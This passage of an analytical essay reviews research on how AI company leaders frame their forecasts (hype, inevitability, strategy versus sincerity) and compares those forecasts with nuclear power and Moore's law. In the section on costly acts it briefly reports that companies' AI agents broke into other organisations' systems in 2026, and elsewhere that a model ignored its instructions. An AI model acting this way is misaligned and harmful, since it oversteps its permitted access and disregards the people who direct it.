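Barkett also gives little weight to passages that point the other way. He treats Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" as a promise of permanent victory for democracy. He acknowledges that Amodei spends several pages on the fragility of democracy and the threat of authoritarian AI, but argues that the hopeful ending absorbs these warnings. That is debatable, because Amodei writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and that it could make propaganda and surveillance much more effective. This leaves the outcome less settled than Barkett suggests. Altman also describes a bad outcome, in which a shortage of computing power leads to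 wars over AI and leaves AI mainly to the rich. But his remedy is to build more chips and power stations, so even the warning supports his company's plans.

The moves are also common in persuasive writing. Barkett himself seems to make a qualified acknowledgment, by his own definition, when he admits that he has no comparison case and then says this makes his claim "more defensible rather than less". Using these moves doesn't make his argument or Altman's forecast wrong.

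A useful test would be to look for the four moves in old forecasts whose outcomes are known. Suppose they appeared in 95% of the false forecasts and 80% of the true ones. Finding them in a forecast previously thought equally likely to be true or false would then raise the probability that it was false from 50% to only 54%. If the moves were equally common in both groups, finding them would not change the probability.

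Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, uses a more systematic method. He looks for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He identified 19 powerful executives and investors, gathered 32 texts of at least 750 words, and chose 14 by the seven people who had written most on the subject. He then coded individual sentences and calculated two scores:

adherence = *P* − *N*

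balance = min(*P*, *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

Here *P* is the weighted number of statements supporting the doctrine per 1,000 words, and *N* is the weighted number opposing it. If *P* is 10 and *N* is 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 0.33. A balance of 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

The scores don't depend on whether a statement is true. For example, a hypothetical 1,000-word article from the 1960s about smallpox vaccination might present the vaccine as the main engine of progress in five sentences, at two points each, and correctly rebut false rumours about it in two more, at one point each. It might also admit one side effect, for one point, and propose one non-technical measure, for two. *P* would be 12 and *N* would be 3, giving an adherence of 9 and a balance of 0.2. The article would therefore count as one-sided techno-supremacy, even though vaccination did eradicate smallpox.

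Pérez-Urbina covers both essays that Barkett read. He rates Altman's as strongly in favour of the doctrine and one-sided, but calls Amodei's "Benign Techno-Optimism" because Amodei tempers his high hopes with doubts and with solutions that don't rely on technology. Both readings could be fair, since Barkett looks for shared moves while Pérez-Urbina assesses how much each author qualifies them. But the contrast weakens Barkett's claim that the two essays have an identical structure.

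Pérez-Urbina's most useful result is that 13 of the 14 texts acknowledge risks, and all 13 follow an acknowledgment with a justification, a technical fix or some other reassurance. Ten of the 14 combine a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. A reader who knows these patterns can look more closely at whether a proposed remedy would work.

Pérez-Urbina's evidence that the leaders' language changed over time is weaker. Adherence rose between the earlier and later texts of five of the seven authors, but if each had been equally likely to rise or fall, at least five would have risen about 23% of the time. The two texts by one author may also differ because one is a newspaper article and the other a blog post. Pérez-Urbina warns against reading the scores as measures of anyone's beliefs.

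Neither study measured how readers responded. Barkett says he can show what the essays attempt but not whether they succeed. Researchers could test this by giving some people the original essay and others a version with the same forecasts but without the four moves, then comparing how much each group trusted the company or opposed regulation.

### Deep hype, inevitability and the uses of AGI

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how a promise can last for years without coming true. Ordinary hype usually fades when a product disappoints. "Deep hype" is a promise to transform civilisation at some vague later date, so no single failure disproves it. Such a promise is especially easy to sustain for a general technology. If a drug company promises a new insulin and it doesn't work, the promise has failed, but AGI that disappoints in offices might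 still transform science.

He calls the stories that sustain such promises "sociotechnical fictions". The term covers scenarios, prototypes and metaphors that make a technology that doesn't yet exist seem real enough to plan for. These fictions are easier to produce than facts and gain credibility from their scientific setting.

Venture capitalists fund companies that tell such stories even when success is unlikely. An investor who puts $1 billion into a company with a 5% chance of becoming 100 times as valuable has an expected payoff of $5 billion, although the investment will probably fail. Large investments in AGI therefore don't show that investors think AGI is likely.

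The story also has to appeal to both customers and shareholders. Customers hear that intelligence will cost little more than electricity, while shareholders expect large profits. Both can be right only if people use an enormous amount of AI or a few companies keep prices above their costs. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, notes that OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits, which is a very different goal from abundance for everyone.

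Altman's timeline of "a few thousand days" for superintelligence fits the idea of deep hype well. His forecasts of agents in 2025, new insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027 don't fit it well, because people can check them, and the first two have been fairly accurate.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the assumptions behind the debate. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AI to transform society, and "skeptics". They think the two sides disagree less about technology than about whether machines can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast and whether progress will keep accelerating. They doubt that science can settle these questions.

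Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential until it nears its ceiling. When such a curve has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential it began on. The margins of error on METR's time horizons are far too wide to reveal a gap that small. Even good data can therefore show that a trend has continued without showing where it will stop.

Fisher and Severini also explain how belief in AGI can make it more likely. A government that thinks a rival will build AGI anyway sees no point in staying out and fears coming second, so it invests. Each side's investment then confirms the other's fear. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

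The AI Now Institute is most concerned about what the promise of AGI displaces. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything can seem to justify any present harm. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who defended the energy use of data centres by arguing that people won't coordinate to stop climate change and that AI has a better chance of solving it. This reasoning is weak even if AGI arrives, since people would still have to agree to use its solutions.

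Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, examines eleven common ideas about AI, including that it can solve political problems neutrally. Before a system could optimise for ending hunger, for instance, people would have to decide politically whether it may cancel debts, change trade treaties or redistribute food, and who should pay. This is a serious objection to the last step of the claim, and it doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

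In *VET*, the computer scientist Morris (2026) tries to examine all sides in the same way. She sorts statements into four narratives: hype, doom, denial and normalcy. The sorting depends on whether a statement presents AI as good or bad, how capable it says AI is, and how fast it says AI will advance. She places Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* under hype. She also lists both men among the signatories of a 2023 statement on the risk of human extinction, which she discusses under doom. The two positions are compatible, because someone who thinks AI will be very powerful has reason for both hope and fear.

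| Study | Material | Does the method check whether forecasts are true? |
|---|---|---|
| Barkett | Two essays from 2024, chosen for their similar type and date | No |
| Pérez-Urbina | 14 texts from 2017 to 2025, chosen by stated rules | No |
| Belsunces Gonçalves | Statements and documents by promoters of AGI, used to develop a theory | It argues that many promises cannot yet be checked |
| Fisher and Severini | Arguments by well-known believers and sceptics | Partly, through past forecasts |
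| Rehak | Eleven prominent ideas, in what he calls a "spotlight analysis" | Partly, through claims about what AI can do |
| AI Now Institute | Company statements, news reports and research | Partly, through a survey and past programmes |
| Morris | Examples of four narratives in American media | Partly, through evidence on abilities and adoption |

### Strategy or sincere belief?

People can believe a story and also use it. In a private email to Musk in January 2016, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be "less open" as the company got closer to building AI. Rehak quotes the email as a sign of who would control the technology. Sutskever added that, for recruitment purposes, sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being. When OpenAI was a month old and had no product to sell, he evidently expected to build powerful AI, and he also saw that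 a public ideal could attract staff.

In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. This is fairly good evidence that he didn't invent the idea to sell ChatGPT. It is weaker evidence that his later optimism is sincere, because he expressed that optimism when he had much more to gain.

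Four kinds of observation could help to separate strategy from belief.

| Observation | If the story is mainly strategy | If leaders sincerely believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Essays appear just before companies sell shares | Dates have little to do with fundraising |
| Outside opinion | Informed people without a stake mostly disagree | Many of them agree |
| Company research | Findings that weaken the story stay private | The company publishes them |
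| Costly acts | The company avoids any large loss | It gives up money or an advantage |

Two essays by AI company leaders appeared shortly before funding announcements, but this is weak evidence that they were timed to help raise money. OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round on 2 October 2024, nine days after *The Intelligence Age*, and Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic six weeks after *Machines of Loving Grace*. A company that raises money every nine months and negotiates for three months each time is negotiating for a third of the year, so one essay in such a period means little. If five essays all fell in such periods, the chance of that happening by coincidence would be about 1 in 240. Nobody seems to have compared all the leaders' essays with a full list of negotiations.

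Warnings have coincided with fundraising too. Altman endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, and later that month OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). In an August headline, The Business Times described the company as "ahead of IPO" (a first sale of shares to the public). A prospectus for such a sale would be more informative than an essay, because American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in it. Readers could compare a company's public promises of abundance with any warning to investors that its technology might never work well enough.

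People without a direct stake give more support to the early steps of the claim than to the promise of abundance. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, cited by the AI Now Institute, 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has since warned that AI may soon surpass people. Independent forecasters accept that AI is advancing quickly, but few expect the economic growth that the leaders describe.

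The companies have published research that weakens their leaders' message. OpenAI reported how often its agents fail at research tasks, and Anthropic released a set of growth scenarios, including one with very modest growth. A company interested only in promotion would have little reason to publish such results. But this candour also earns trust, and outsiders can't see what the companies chose not to publish. If the companies publicly listed their planned studies before knowing the results, outsiders could see whether unwelcome findings were being withheld.

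Costly acts are the best test in principle, because a company loses little by making a statement. If a new model would raise a company's yearly revenue of $60 billion by 10%, delaying it for six weeks would cost about $700 million. The pauses of 2026 were therefore probably expensive, but the companies also had business reasons for them. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and another incident could have brought lawsuits or harsher regulation. A company trying to protect its business would have made much the same decision as one trying to protect the public.

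Pérez-Urbina recommends checking words against actions, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show why. They contain the strongest opposition to techno-supremacy in his collection. The policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge for cases in which it lacks a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Amodei may have been sincere in 2023, but the company weakened the commitment when keeping it threatened to put it at a competitive disadvantage.

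Critics argue that the industry's warnings about AI don't prove its sincerity, because the warnings also serve its interests. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of catastrophe advertises the product, since a machine that could end civilisation must be extremely capable. It adds that such warnings encourage an arms race with China, which helps American companies. Fisher and Severini report that the investor Marc Andreessen, who is no critic of the industry, suspects some executives of calling for regulation to keep out new competitors.

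The reply is strong, but if boasts and warnings both count as marketing, nothing a company says could be evidence against the theory. A general statement that AI could be dangerous carries little commercial risk and makes the technology sound impressive, whereas an admission that a particular model ignored its instructions gives customers a reason not to buy it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made such admissions, though sometimes only after an incident they could hardly have kept secret.

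Even proof of a strategic motive would not settle whether the forecast is true. If Altman would have promised abundance whether or not he expected it, his promise is not evidence for or against the forecast.

### Two earlier promises

In September 1954, Lewis Strauss, the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told a meeting of science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". Strauss also expected an end to famine, effortless travel and much longer lives, so his speech has much in common with what AI leaders say now.

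Strauss's optimism was part of a larger campaign. The government paid for research, helped to build demonstration plants and in 1957 limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Manufacturers sold early reactors at fixed prices that turned out to be far too low. American utilities eventually ordered about 250 reactors, then cancelled nearly half of them. Those begun between 1966 and 1977 cost, on average, around three times their original estimates. The wider promise clearly shaped investment, though nobody can say how many of these orders Strauss's phrase inspired.

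The mistake was to think mainly about the cost of fuel. Suppose a one-gigawatt reactor costs $8 billion, runs 90% of the time and has to earn 8% of its cost each year to repay its investors. Its electricity must then sell for about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, not counting the cost of uranium or power lines. AI is similar in that most of the money goes on chips and buildings. But American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, whereas the price of a given level of AI has fallen every year.

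A few months before Strauss's speech, his own agency had told Congress only that nuclear power might eventually cost about as much as conventional electricity. Some historians think Strauss was referring to fusion, which the agency was working on in secret. Either way, the agency's cost estimates were a better guide for readers in 1954 than its chairman's speech.

Moore's law helped to bring about the progress it predicted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then research director at the chip maker Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. He later changed this to every two years. The forecast gave the industry a common timetable. Chip designers planned products for factories that didn't yet exist, and equipment makers knew what those factories would need. From the early 1990s, companies wrote the timetable into a shared roadmap, so any firm that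 fell behind knew it would lose customers.

Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell chip, made of two joined pieces of silicon, had 208 billion in 2024. That is just over 26 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. Belief alone couldn't have achieved this. It was physically possible to keep shrinking transistors, and each new generation earned enough money to pay for the next. Nuclear power also had believers and public money, but its costs didn't fall.

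The forecasts by Moore and Strauss show that a speaker's interests can be a poor guide to whether a forecast is right, though two cases prove little. Moore was right even though he worked for a company that stood to gain from his forecast. Strauss, a public official who wasn't selling reactors, was wrong, although his agency existed partly to promote them.

The comparison also suggests which parts of the AI promise could be self-fulfilling. Confident forecasts can attract money for chips, researchers and data, and so help produce better agents. But they can't make a slow disease progress faster in a clinical trial, and they might even make broad abundance harder to achieve, because investors expect a large share of the gains.

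### The sceptics' interests and their record

Critics have interests too, though usually much smaller ones. Fisher and Severini, who work in a university government department, conclude that the debate needs more philosophers and political theorists. Barkett calls for more work in his own field. Pérez-Urbina proposes an AI tool to detect the doctrine he named. The AI Now Institute campaigns against the power of large technology companies, so it would be awkward for the institute if their products made most people much better off. These interests don't refute the critics' arguments, just as Altman's interests don't refute his, though some readers mistakenly think they do.

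Forecasters have erred both by predicting unlimited growth and by setting its limit too low. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal production to human thought, and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet use in 2005 and put the ceiling at about 72%. According to Fisher and Severini, internet use has reached about 92% in the United States and is still rising, though Modis had warned that his estimate was only notional.

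The AI Now Institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American programme of the 1980s, as a warning. The government spent a billion dollars on it, hoping that more computing power and data would produce general advances in AI, but the programme failed to meet its own goals. The warning is fair, since official enthusiasm for an approach doesn't prove that it will work. But scaling has since worked far better with vastly more computing power, so the programme may have had the right idea too early.

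The institute also dismissed FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a poor guide to whether AI could cure cancer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest section, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The criticism still holds, because success in mathematics hasn't yet led to comparable success in medicine or a clear rise in productivity.

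Some technical objections in the critical studies have not held up. Rehak writes that language models recombine their training text and mimic style, and that "nothing else is possible with this technology". A model that proves an open conjecture in a computer-checkable form has done more than that, whether or not one calls it understanding. This does not affect his political argument about hunger, so readers need to judge the technical and political arguments separately, just as they need to separate Altman's evidence from his promises.

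Sceptics have often been right about timing. Morris points out that self-driving taxis have spread much more slowly than their makers predicted, despite better safety records than human drivers. Regulation, infrastructure and public distrust held them back. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained of reading in the newspapers every day that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognise patterns, and would soon take over people's jobs. He was right that the newspapers were exaggerating. Computers now do all three tasks very well, but they took another 25 to 45 years to reach that level, and they still haven't taken over most people's jobs.
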